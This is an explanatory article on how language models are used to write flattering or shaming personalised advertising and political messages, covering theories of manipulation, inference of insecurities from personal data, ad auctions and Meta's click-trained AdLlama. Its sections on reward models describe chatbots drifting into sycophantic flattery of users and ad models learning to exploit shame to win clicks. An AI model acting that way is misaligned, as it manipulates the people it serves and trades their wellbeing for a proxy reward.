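# Personalized flattery and shame in AI-generated advertising and political messaging

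## What flattery and shame do in a persuasive message

Advertisers and political campaigns have always appealed to how people see themselves. With a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and can write and converse, they can now draft a separate message for each recipient, based on what they know or guess about that person. Some senders praise recipients in the terms they like to use about themselves, while others target their insecurities. Critics call both practices manipulative, and defenders answer that advertising has never done anything else. Their dispute raises older questions about what praise and shame are, and when it is wrong to use them on someone.

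Take two invented messages from the same gym:

> You've trained three mornings a week since January. Most people had quit by February. We keep the 6 a.m. slots for members with that kind of discipline, and yours is open until Friday.

> Beach season is nine weeks away. You saw your stomach in last year's photos, and so did everyone else. Start on Monday.

And two from the same campaign, for a council candidate named Odell:

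> You read the whole budget when your neighbours read the headline. This town runs on voters like you. Give Odell $15 today.

> Everyone else on your street voted in the last council election, and they can look up who didn't. Don't be that neighbour. Vote Odell on Tuesday.

Flattery here means praising the recipient, sincerely or not, to win agreement, money or a vote. The lines about the stomach and the street are shame appeals, which make recipients feel deficient as people, or open to others' disapproval, and offer a way out. A small rewrite turns the street message into a guilt appeal: "You missed the council vote in May, and the library levy failed by forty votes. You can help put that right on Tuesday." This version makes recipients feel bad about something they failed to do, without claiming anything about what sort of people they are.

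All of these messages work the same way. The sender first changes how the reader sees themselves and wants to be seen, then presents a purchase, a donation or a vote as the way to keep that new self-image or repair it. After the praise for discipline, turning down the 6 a.m. slot feels a little like giving that discipline up. After the line about the photos, the only relief the message offers is signing up. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists the shaming version, known in slang as "negging", among everyday tactics of manipulation. For the praising version, *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) draws on self-affirmation theory, which holds that people want to protect their sense of worth and so readily accept praise that fits a favourable view of themselves.

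Psychologists usually distinguish guilt, which is about an act ("I did a bad thing"), from shame, which is about the whole self ("I am not good enough") and often involves an imagined audience. A bad act suggests its own remedy, such as an apology, a repayment, or turning up next time, but shame suggests no particular remedy, so the sender of a message is free to supply one. In practice the two feelings overlap, since many readers who are told they missed a vote will conclude that they are the sort of person who misses votes.

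### What changes when a model does the writing

Eylon and Heyd (2008) point out in *Flattery* that successful flattery requires knowledge of a particular person's vanity and ambition, and the skill to make a compliment sound honest and well founded. Flattery therefore had to be done one person at a time. A courtier could flatter a king and a salesman could flatter a customer, but a billboard writer could only give every passer-by the same compliment, such as that they deserved better.

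Collecting personal data became cheap before writing personalized messages did. A profile is the set of facts and guesses that a sender or platform holds about someone. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, described profiles that often held thousands of data points about each individual, and platforms that adapt to each user in real time. But people still had to write the messages. A copywriter can write twenty versions of an advertisement in a day, while an LLM can write two hundred thousand, with each further version costing close to nothing. This lowers the cost of personalized messages, but by itself implies nothing about their effect.

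Microtargeting means choosing which message each person or small group receives based on their profile. A campaign can do that with four printed leaflets, sending the one about crime to some streets and the one about schools to others. Tailoring goes further by fitting the wording to the profile, so that a phrase like "three mornings a week since January" appears in only one reader's message. A generic message uses no profile and is meant to persuade anyone.

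The gain from tailoring is the effect of a tailored message minus the effect of a good generic message on the same people. Suppose 2% of a gym's mailing list would join without any message, 5% after a good generic one and 6% after a tailored one. The tailored message raises the share who join by four percentage points, but only one of those points comes from the tailoring. The gain could also be negative. Eylon and Heyd report that Bernard de Mandeville, the eighteenth-century moralist, held that the wider the audience for praise, the less people suspect the motives behind it. If he was right, a gym that compliments one reader on a training schedule it has no obvious reason to know about would arouse more suspicion than a gym that praises all its readers.

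### When such an appeal is manipulation

Manipulation, loosely defined, is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of giving them reasons. Philosophers agree on little beyond that, and whether the gym example counts as manipulation depends on whose account one uses.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, in which someone intentionally and covertly steers another person's decision by targeting and exploiting weak points in how that person decides. Influence is covert if the target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying. On this view, the line about the photos is not manipulative merely because it stings, since anyone can see what the gym is trying to do. But readers cannot see why the gym chose them, or why it chose that night. In Susser and colleagues' example, a doctor who puts contact details in a banner on a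 health website is unlikely to manipulate visitors, but a psychiatrist who advertises to people with suspected depression, only at the hours when they are likely to feel worst, is manipulating them. Similarly, the gym's photo message would be rude if it went to the whole mailing list, but the same message would be manipulative if it went at eleven at night to people whose profiles suggest an eating disorder.

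But a lot of manipulation happens in full view. As Noggle observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, guilt trips are hard to miss, and so are peer pressure and nagging. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), the law professor was asked to define manipulation. He first said that his self-image would suffer if people disliked his book, mentioned his two children and two dogs, and wondered how he would cope. Then he told the interviewer that this had been an act of manipulation. Susser and colleagues reply that open guilting is probably a failed attempt at covert manipulation, and that people who know about an influence can take it into account when they decide. That seems too hopeful about shame, because a reader can know that the gym is trying to manipulate them and still feel sick about the photos.

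*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) argues that manipulation is wrong because the manipulator tries to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from the standards for them, as the manipulator understands those standards. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and make the important things stand out. Noggle compares this to lying, which is asserting what the speaker disbelieves. One of Noggle's test cases is an advertiser who tells no outright lie but tries to create the impression that a certain car will make its owner the epitome of youth and sex appeal. The gym's copywriter is in the same position if he or she thinks that a soft stomach is nothing to be ashamed of. For Noggle, a message can be manipulative even if the reader notices what it is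 doing, because people can know that someone is playing on their emotions and still give in.

On this account, someone who describes starving children in vivid detail so that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight has not manipulated the listener. A sincere advertiser does not manipulate either, though Noggle doubts in a footnote that any exist. So an Odell volunteer who sincerely believes non-voters should be ashamed is at worst harsh or mistaken.

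This test is awkward to apply to messages written by an LLM, because there may be no copywriter with an opinion about what they say. The client asks for sign-ups, the model drafts a thousand variants, and software keeps whichever ones get clicks. Noggle sets out the possible responses in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in March 2026. One can drop the requirement of intent, or keep it and conclude that such systems either never manipulate or do so in a looser sense. The philosopher Michael Klenk's proposal looks the most useful for advertising. He defines manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the method shows them any reason to do what one wants. A campaign that tells a system to maximise donations and never checks how it does so fits that definition, even if nobody on the staff meant to shame anyone.

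Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, instead calls an appeal manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage people's ability to reflect and deliberate "sufficiently", a word he leaves vague on purpose so that manipulation comes in degrees. His examples include a car company that shows a sleek couple arriving at a glamorous party, and a candidate who sets ugly photographs of an opponent to frightening music. People tolerate such appeals, and Sunstein thinks it would be "a bit inhuman" to try to eliminate them all. The ethical objection is stronger when the manipulator's goals are selfish or venal, and when the attempt succeeds in bypassing people's deliberation. Both gym messages, including the flattering one, do poorly by this standard because they give the reader nothing to weigh, such as the price or whether the gym is any good. The guilt appeal about the library levy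 does better because the forty-vote margin is a reason to vote.

### What is wrong with a true compliment

Praise is the harder case because the reader may have earned it. Eylon and Heyd argue that flattery is to compliments what lying is to assertions. They contrast it with bribery. A gold coin used as a bribe keeps its value, but a compliment used to flatter does not, because its value is the information it gives the hearer. The gym's reader may really have trained three mornings a week, but learns nothing from being praised for it, even though the praise is true. The gym would have kept quiet unless it wanted something, and would have said something false just as readily if that had served its purpose.

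Praise from an AI system is counterfeit if the system would produce it whatever the facts were. This argument requires only that the praise be unreliable, whereas Noggle's test requires an author with beliefs. Eylon and Heyd apply the argument even to flatterers who do not understand their own motives. Du and colleagues trace AI sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with and flatter their users, to training and design that favour agreement, not to self-interest. The argument can therefore apply to AI praise without settling what the system intended.

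Eylon and Heyd follow Plato in arguing that flattery damages the victim's character, whereas ordinary deception damages the victim's interests. Flattery gives victims a false picture of themselves and passes off a fake relationship as a real one. Eylon and Heyd place little blame on the victim, because other people's opinions matter and honest praise is worth having. Openness to praise is therefore a good trait, and the flatterer exploits it. Trusting people are the most exposed, along with the vain and those desperate for love. Constant suspicion would protect them, but they could then never accept a compliment from anyone. A flatterer can exploit even suspicion, as the conspirator Decius does in *Julius Caesar* when he flatters Caesar by telling him that Caesar hates flatterers.

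Bystanders offer some protection against flattery. Du and colleagues note that people often flatter each other in front of bystanders, who may ridicule the flattery, whereas a chatbot's user usually receives it alone. The reader of a message sent to nobody else also receives its flattery alone.

### The case for the defence

Complaints about manipulative advertising predate the internet. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared advertising to an assault by demons who gave a man a passion for silk shirts one day and kitchenware the next. Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites two sceptics of such criticism. Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates its audience, and Michael Phillips argued in 1997, from a large body of empirical evidence, that critics vastly overestimate its power. Both were writing about advertisements that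 many people saw at once, so their case is stronger for billboards than for personalized messages. But it is still fair to expect critics to support their claims with evidence. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a manipulated person can remain fully autonomous, and that anyone who says online manipulation deprives people of autonomy has to show it empirically.

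Some influence like this is plainly kind. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen considers calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means, so that a conversation can go smoothly, to be manipulation, but he sees nothing bad in it. A trainer does something similar by telling a nervous beginner that they are doing well.

Shame also has defenders. Noggle allows that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulation at all if what they prefer to do is seriously immoral, and the same applies to shame. A landlord who leaves tenants without heating in January ought to feel ashamed, and a neighbour who says so has given him a reason. Voting is arguably a milder but fair norm, since everyone benefits from it and most people can comply, whereas no such norm requires a flat stomach. But the street message goes beyond what the voting norm supports. That norm covers conduct, so an appeal to guilt would be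 enough, and the norm gives no reason to vote for Odell over anyone else.

Some of these cases differ in whether the message is true. If the reader skipped half of those mornings, or half the street stayed at home in May, the sender has lied, and we can object to that without a theory of manipulation. Concealment matters even when every word is true, as when a gym tells forty thousand people, in messages tailored to each of them, that they are unusually disciplined. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Sunstein describes an email saying that one of his publications, which was about manipulation, had been "provisionally selected" for a "Best Researcher Award" and asking him to click a link.

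Exploiting a known weakness is the gravest of these features and the one that depends most on the profile. In his conversation with the American Academy of Sciences and Letters, Sunstein warned that algorithms that register each person's vulnerability make it possible to manipulate people into buying things. He left open whether disclosure and social norms or the law should address this. Praise can exploit a weakness, just as shame can. For example, a campaign might infer from a widower's profile that he has few visitors and write to him every week about how much the candidate values his judgement, without ever insulting him or stating anything he could disprove.

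## How a system infers a person's self-image and insecurities

A gym can praise a member for training three mornings a week without inferring anything about their self-image, because its turnstile records every visit. A message that plays on people's shame about their bodies is harder to target. Few people tell a gym that they feel this shame, so the sender usually has to guess who does from what they have typed, bought or clicked.

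### What the records reveal, and who holds them

The easiest facts to use are those people state themselves in sign-up forms, biographies and quizzes. These mostly show the self-image a person wants others to see. People admit insecurities when they have a reason to, such as when a weight-loss app asks for their current and target weights. Whoever ran the form has the answers, as does anyone they share them with.

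Purchases and browsing reveal things people would leave out of a biography, such as a concealer they reorder every month or a late-night search for the price of a hair transplant. A shop has records only of its own sales, but banks, search engines and advertising networks collect data across many shops and sites.

Social media platforms hold users' posts, photos, likes and private messages, as well as material that users have deleted. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook (now Meta), wrote in her answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), that the inputs Meta analyses include deleted posts. Anyone can read the public part of this material and can now use an LLM to summarise it.

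In the United States, voter files list who is registered, where they live and which elections they voted in, but not whom they voted for. Election offices keep these files, and parties and commercial vendors add phone numbers, estimated incomes and predicted opinions. The Odell campaign would need only a file like this for its message about neighbours who stayed at home. The file shows whether someone can honestly think of themselves as a reliable voter, but very little about what else they might be ashamed of. Data brokers, which collect and resell personal records, can supply more personal details. Wynn-Williams alleged that Meta supplemented its own data with brokers' records of people's financial transactions, health and browsing.

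Conversations with chatbots are the richest input, because people explain themselves in them. A user who wants help choosing a dress may mention that she has avoided cameras since her sister's wedding, so the system doesn't have to infer her insecurity. The company that runs the chatbot holds what she wrote and may also hold text she didn't write. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) describes a revised Facebook privacy policy that covers users' prompts, the AI's responses, and what other people tell Meta's AI about a user.

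### Predicting traits from likes

A system can predict traits that people have not stated. The best-known early demonstration is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), by Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel. More than 58,000 volunteers shared their Facebook likes, and many of them also filled in a personality questionnaire. The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each page someone could like. They compressed the tens of thousands of columns into 100 summary dimensions, based on which pages people tended to like together, and fitted a regression that gave each dimension a weight. Then they tested the regression on people whose answers they had not used to fit it. Such a model can predict a trait without a theory of why certain pages go with it.

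Most of this research predicts the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Neuroticism, the tendency to worry and to feel bad about oneself, comes closest to insecurity, but a neuroticism score doesn't show what a person is insecure about. Researchers report accuracy as a correlation between the predicted score and the questionnaire score, where 0 means the prediction is useless and 1 means it is perfect. Kosinski and colleagues got 0.43 for openness and about 0.30 for neuroticism.

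With a correlation of 0.30, about 60% of the people the model places in the more neurotic half belong there, compared with 50% by chance.

Two years later Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell published *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), with a sample of 86,220 volunteers. Predictions from Facebook likes correlated at 0.56 with people's own questionnaire answers, against 0.49 for ratings by a Facebook friend. The comparison became famous, but it is easy to overinterpret. A correlation of 0.56 puts only about 69% of people on the correct side of the median for a trait. The friends also filled in a ten-item form, which gave them no way to report, for example, that someone hates being photographed.

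Spending gives a weaker signal. Joe Gladstone, Sandra Matz and Alain Lemaire, in *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred From Spending?* (2019), matched two million bank transactions to survey answers from 2,193 account holders. The correlation averaged 0.15 for the Big Five personality traits and was 0.33 for materialism, or how much possessions matter to a person's sense of success. An advertiser selling status would presumably care more about materialism than about the Big Five combined.

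### Language models that read the text directly

Training each of these models required data from thousands of people who had also taken a questionnaire. An LLM can be used without collecting such data, since anyone can paste in a text and ask how neurotic its author is. The accuracy of the answer depends heavily on how the text was produced.

Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, used interviews in which 555 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. In the same session, 518 of them also gave valid answers to a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. GPT-4.1 Mini, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 and a small DeepSeek model scored each speaker's personality from the transcripts. The highest correlation between a model's scores and the questionnaire scores was 0.25, for conscientiousness. For neuroticism, no model's correlation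 exceeded 0.15 in the main test, and the Llama model's was slightly negative. Telling the models to reason step by step did not help. A fourth model, GPT-4o Mini, did little better than chance on most traits when given only about a hundred words.

When Zhu and colleagues ran the same model three times on the same interviews, though, it gave nearly identical neuroticism scores. A marketer who checked the tool only by rerunning it could mistake this consistency for accuracy.

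A chatbot infers personality better when it can ask the questions itself. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), scores from a conversation with an LLM correlated with scores from a 50-item questionnaire at 0.38 to 0.58, depending on the trait. For comparison, the paper cites earlier results of 0.29 to 0.33 for an LLM reading Facebook posts and 0.25 to 0.40 for ChatGPT reading other text. Follow-up questions probably explain part of the improvement. The questionnaires may also contribute, because a ten-item form measures each trait with only two questions, and the resulting measurement error lowers the correlation however good the model is.

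Participants in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* rated the chatbot's and the questionnaire's descriptions of them as equally accurate, at about four out of five. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because psychologists have known since the 1940s that people will accept a vague personality sketch as a very accurate description of themselves. But the ratings do suggest that a sender can get a profile somewhat wrong and still sound perceptive.

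Advertising systems mostly read what people happened to write, as the models did with the interviews, and can rarely conduct an assessment. But they may have months of text. The models in the interview study are also well behind today's, and it would be surprising if a current one with a year of someone's chats did no better than 0.25, though how much better is unknown. A sender with such chats may hardly need to infer the trait. Zhu and colleagues suggest that LLMs detect explicit signs of behaviour better than hidden psychological traits, and a message like "I've avoided cameras since the wedding" is a very explicit sign.

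### A trait and a bad day

Neuroticism changes over years, but feeling worthless after failing an exam may last only an evening. A sender who wants to reach people that evening needs recent, timestamped data, and a record of likes built up over years is nearly useless. Kosinski and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to predict satisfaction with life from likes. The correlation was only 0.17, and they suggested that passing moods had added noise to people's answers.

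Moods are also hard to read from ordinary speech. For *The Language of Well-Being* (2020), Jessie Sun and colleagues had 185 people wear a small audio recorder for a week and report their emotions four times a day. A standard program counted the positive and negative words in the recordings, and the counts had no significant relation to how people said they felt. An LLM can extract far more from text than a word counter can, so current systems may do better, but the result shows that people leave much of their mood out of what they say. An LLM can easily detect the mood of someone who types "I feel like such a failure tonight", but not of someone who feels the same and only asks for a pasta recipe.

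Mistaking how someone sounds in a piece of writing for their usual temperament produces errors in both directions. A cheerful person describing a terrible month may sound neurotic, and a chronically anxious person may write brisk, confident emails.

### The 2017 Facebook document

The best-known case of inferring users' moods for advertisers became public on 1 May 2017, when the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a leaked Facebook document. The 23-page document covered users as young as 14, according to IBTimes UK's *Facebook targeting 'insecure' children and young people, leaked secret document reveals*. Facebook could reportedly monitor posts and pictures in real time and spot "moments when young people need a confidence boost". According to an article on The Conversation, the analysis drew on 6.4 million young people at school, at university and in work. It claimed to tell when they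 felt "stressed", "defeated", "anxious", "stupid" or "useless", and also covered body confidence, working out and losing weight.

Facebook's *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* called the premise of the newspaper's story misleading. The company said it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state. It said an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that the analysis relied on anonymous, aggregated data and was never used to target advertisements. Facebook conceded that the research had not gone through its normal review.

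Wynn-Williams, who worked at the company from 2011 to 2017, contradicted this under oath on 9 April 2025. She told a Senate subcommittee that Facebook could identify when 13-to-17-year-olds felt worthless, helpless or like a failure, and that it passed this information to advertisers. She said that if a 13-year-old girl deleted a selfie, the company treated it as a good moment to sell her a beauty product. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, gives the exchange and Meta's description of Wynn-Williams's memoir as a mix of "out-of-date and previously reported claims" and false accusations about its executives. In later written answers, Wynn-Williams said that emotional targeting was widespread throughout her years at the company.

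The two accounts cannot both be right, and the public evidence does not quite settle which is. Some of the leaked findings fit Facebook's version. For example, an analyst could learn from aggregated data that young people looked ahead early in the week and reflected on the past at weekends. Responding to a deleted selfie is different, because it requires watching one girl and acting within minutes or hours. In support of her written answers, Wynn-Williams cited a 2016 piece of Facebook marketing research on how brands can tap into emotions and a patent application for inferring personality traits, including emotional stability, from users' activity. These show that the company was interested and had thought about the method, but not that it sold such targeting. The strongest evidence may be a document from Wynn-Williams that Senator Richard Blumenthal described at the hearing as showing Facebook's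 advertising division "developing tools to target teens that were insecure and depressed".

No published account includes information on how often the system was right about a teenager's mood. The document was a pitch to an advertiser, which is a reason both to worry about the abilities it described and to doubt that the system had them.

### How companies use chatbot conversations to choose advertisements

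Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its AI to personalise advertisements in most regions. In its announcement, Meta (2025) gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and then sees advertisements for hiking boots. It said it does not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership for advertising. That list follows the categories privacy law usually treats as sensitive. Many common insecurities fall outside it, including being single at forty, earning less than one's friends and looking old. Meta excludes a worry about one's stomach only if it counts that as health.

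OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October it had extended them to 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The advertisements appear below the chatbot's answers for adults on the free plan and the paid Go plan. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system uses the current conversation and, if personalisation is on, the user's past chats, saved memories and earlier reactions to advertisements. In August 2026 OpenAI told marketers that advertisements could therefore reflect people's "broader interests and preferences" as well as what they were currently asking about.

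A language model does part of the matching by interpreting the chat and nominating candidate advertisements, while a separate step turns the conversation into search queries and looks for matches (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*, 2026). Advertisers cannot see those queries, and Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, reported in late November that OpenAI had no plans to show them. Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks, so a gym that advertises on ChatGPT cannot find out which users dislike photos of themselves. The gym supplies the ad copy and some hints about the contexts it suits, while OpenAI's system has the conversation.

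OpenAI also says that advertisements do not appear near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. On the same page, the company does not promise as clearly that a conversation about depression in March won't influence the advertisement beside a question about shoes in April.

Google's position is the least settled of the three. In mid-January 2026, it said it had no current plans for advertisements in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*), although it was already placing them around AI-written answers in its search engine. That was eleven months ago, and its plans may have changed since.

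Meta and OpenAI both describe matching advertisements to people's interests, and neither says it scores users for insecurity. But OpenAI selects advertisements partly by their expected "outcomes". If people who complain about their photos tend to click on gym advertisements, a system like that can learn the pattern without anyone labelling it as an insecurity.

### When the guess is wrong

Suppose the gym sends its photo message to everyone a classifier flags as ashamed of their body. Of 1,000,000 people, 10% have this insecurity. The classifier correctly flags 70% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the rest.

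| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the insecurity | 70,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Do not have it | 180,000 | 720,000 | 900,000 |
| Total | 250,000 | 750,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 28% of the people who get the message have the insecurity it targets. The classifier is wrong about a smaller share of people without the insecurity than of people with it, but there are nine times as many people without it.

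These invented figures make the classifier look slightly more accurate than the research on LLMs would justify. If the insecurity is defined as being in the top tenth on a trait that follows a bell curve, and the system flags the 250,000 people with the highest predicted scores, then at a correlation of 0.58, the best result from the chatbot interviews, about 26% of those flagged would have the insecurity. At 0.25, the best result from the recorded interviews, about 16% would.

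Studies of inference stop at the prediction, so any account of what happens to the other 180,000 is mostly reasoning. Many will ignore the message, and some will take offence and think less of the gym. But the message also implies to people who were content with their bodies that everyone else saw a problem in their photos, and some of them will look again and develop the insecurity that the system was supposed to detect. A misdirected compliment is much less likely to hurt, since people have little reason to be upset when told they are more disciplined than they are.

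A classifier's errors will not be spread evenly, because the people it wrongly flags tend to resemble those it is looking for. They will include dietitians, as well as parents worried about a daughter's eating. They may also include people recovering from an eating disorder, who often write about their bodies and have worked hard to stop being ashamed of them.

The gym has little reason to care about these errors. Suppose 3% of the people with the insecurity sign up after the message, and 0.5% of the others do. That gives the gym 2,100 members from the first group and 900 from the second, or 3,000 in total. A stricter classifier might catch 40% of the people with the insecurity and wrongly flag only 5% of the rest. It would send 85,000 messages, 47% of them to the right people, and spare 135,000 people without the insecurity an insulting message, but it would bring in only 1,425 members.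 When each extra message costs almost nothing, the gym does better with the looser classifier, and its sales figures don't record the people who looked at their photos again and did not join.

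## How tailored messages are written, selected and delivered

Once the gym has a list of people who may be ashamed of their bodies, it writes and sends its messages in the same steps as a political campaign. The sender gives a model a goal, such as sign-ups, and whatever it knows about the readers. The model writes many variants. People or software discard some and test the rest, and then a delivery system decides who sees which of the remaining messages and sends them.

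How personal a message can be depends on who holds the profile. A campaign that sends its own text messages has the voter file, so it can have a model write to one person at a time. An advertiser on a large platform usually can't, because the platform doesn't share its profiles. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Text Generation tool, in which an LLM suggests new versions of an advertiser's existing advertisement without using any reader's profile. The advertiser picks or edits the ones they like, and up to five versions can run at once. The message becomes personal only later, when Meta's software chooses which version to show each person.

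### Three ways to fit a text to its reader

*LLMs4All* (2025), a review of how academic fields use LLMs, predicts that campaigns will adapt "tone, framing, and issue salience" to individual voters. A model can change the tone of a message, add a theme the reader cares about, or choose which facts to stress. Suppose a public library wants people to renew their cards. To vary the tone, the model might write "We would be delighted to welcome you back" to a retired judge and "Your card's about to run out. Two minutes and it's sorted" to a student. It might add gardening, a theme unrelated to library cards, by telling a keen gardener that there will be time to read once the bulbs are in. To stress different facts, it might mention the children's story hour first to a parent and the audiobooks first to someone with a long commute.

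All of these methods can be used to flatter or shame. Added themes are the easiest way to bring in a reader's self-image, as the gym did with "discipline". Selective emphasis is the hardest to object to, since every version can be true. But if Odell's campaign stresses lower taxes to residents of one street and a new swimming pool to residents of the next, both groups get a wrong idea of the budget.

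Models also tailor text without being asked. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT remarks by a set of personas, through either its memory or its custom instructions, without stating the personas' politics. ChatGPT's answers shifted to match the views it could infer. So if a campaign pastes a voter's old posts into a model and asks only for a friendly reminder, the model may write a partisan one.

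### Why senders test types of message

Senders usually choose between two variants of a message by showing each to a random group and counting the responses. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between response rates of 2.6% and 2.0%, a sender needs roughly 10,000 readers for each variant.

A sender can't run such a test on a message that only one person will read, but can compare types of message, such as all those that open with praise against all those that open with the price. If praise works better, the model writes more messages that open with praise, though the wording still differs from reader to reader. The test shows which approach works better on average, but not whether a particular message suited the person who got it.

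### How an auction can select shame

On the big platforms, the final choice of message happens in an auction. When someone opens Facebook or Instagram, Meta instantly compares the advertisements competing for the slot, and according to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*, the company says it does this billions of times a day. The highest bidder does not always win. Google's help page *About the Display Network ad auction* says that its auction ranks advertisements on bids, campaign goals and a quality score. For Facebook, the marketing agency Power Digital gives this formula:

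total value = bid × predicted chance of a response + quality score

The middle term is a prediction about a particular person. According to Jon Loomer's practitioner's guide, *How to Win the Meta Ad Auction*, it is based on the kinds of content that person has engaged with before, including who posted it and its format.

Suppose the gym runs two versions of its ad and bids $1 per click on both. The neutral version gives the class times and the price, while the shaming version is the message about last year's photos.

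| Variant | Bid per click | Predicted response | Value per view, before quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $1 | 2.0% | 2.0 cents |
| Shaming | $1 | 2.6% | 2.6 cents |

If the quality scores are equal, the shaming variant wins the auction because its overall score is higher, even though nobody at the gym asked for a shaming ad. The gym would have to bid $1.30 on the neutral variant to make the two equal.

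An average response of 2.6% can also hide large differences between people. Suppose the shaming variant gets a 5.0% response from a quarter of the audience and 1.8% from everyone else, while the neutral one gets 2.0% from both groups. A system that predicts each person's response will show the shaming variant to the first group and the neutral one to the rest, raising the overall response to 2.75%. It thereby directs shame at the people who respond to it most, even though nobody tailored the text to them.

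The quality score could change the result. If the shaming variant's score were more than 0.6 cents lower, the neutral variant would win on the average figures. But for the quarter of people who respond strongly, the gap is 3 cents, so they would still see the shaming variant after a one-cent penalty. Protecting them would take a penalty of more than 3 cents, several times what appears adequate on average.

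The score's effect also depends on what it measures. If it counts how often people hide or report an advertisement, readers who feel insulted will lower it, but those who feel ashamed and click will not. The Keyword describes Meta's score as covering relevance as well as quality, and a message about stomachs may look highly relevant to people who worry about theirs. A policy banning such a message would instead remove the variant before bidding began.

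### Training a model on clicks

The auction can only choose among existing texts, but training a model on clicks changes which texts it writes. Meta has published an unusually detailed account of how it trained a model this way.

The first version of Text Generation, released in November 2023, was trained to imitate curated advertisements. Its training examples were existing advertisements rewritten according to instructions such as "make actionable", "empathize" and "pose as a question". To improve on it, Jiang and colleagues used records of tests in which advertisers had tried several human-written texts with the same image and targeting. In each pair of texts, they marked the one with the higher click-through rate (the share of people shown an advertisement who click on it) as preferred.

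They used these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that scores advertising text. Under the standard method they used, a text that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred. They then had the writing model produce text and repeatedly adjusted it to earn higher scores, a process called reinforcement learning. They subtracted points for drifting too far from the original model's style and for length, because the model tended to write too much. The formula has no term for whether readers bought anything or how they felt afterwards.

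Meta tested the resulting model, AdLlama, for ten weeks from February to April 2024. It randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a version trained only by imitation, and they created about 640,000 ad variations. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. Given the reported standard error, the relative increase could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created more variations, averaging 19.9 each compared with 16.8.

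This is good evidence that training on clicks produces text that gets more clicks, though the size of the improvement is uncertain. All five researchers worked at Meta at the time, which gave them access to data no outsider has. The experiment compared two LLMs, so it doesn't show how either compares with a human copywriter. It also didn't measure the gain from tailoring, because the reward model learned from everyone's clicks combined. Since the outcome was clicks, the experiment doesn't distinguish text that got more clicks by making readers feel fat from text that did so by offering a discount.

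Jiang and colleagues used a fixed set of past results, but they suggest that a later system could learn from the performance of its own advertisements and try formats that no advertiser has used. Such a system would be more worrying in one respect, because it could discover a shaming style by itself, while AdLlama could pick one up only if human copywriters had already used it successfully.

Jiang and colleagues present their method as an extension of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chatbots. In that training, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one, a reward model learns from their choices, and the chatbot learns to score well with the reward model. If people choose the answer that agrees with them 55 times out of 100 when two answers are otherwise equal, the reward model will score agreement a little higher. Training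 will then push the chatbot towards agreement in every conversation, which can make it sycophantic without anyone intending it.

Training a model on clicks creates the same kind of pressure as training it on human ratings, but people judge less carefully when they click. A paid rater comparing two answers has time to notice that one of them is gushing, while someone scrolling through a feed either clicks or moves on. Models trained on clicks won't necessarily flatter, though. Chatbot users often ask about their own work and opinions, so agreeing with them is an easy way to please them. Advertisements can attract clicks in other ways, and a low price may be more effective than any compliment.

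### What advertisers and campaigns use in late 2026

Much of this is now routine in commercial advertising. Loomer notes that Meta usually also sets the bids, so a small gym can supply a sentence, a picture and a budget, choose among the suggested texts, and leave the rest to the platform. Advertisers and the platform divide the work similarly for advertisements in ChatGPT. As the companies describe them, neither system writes a new text for each viewer.

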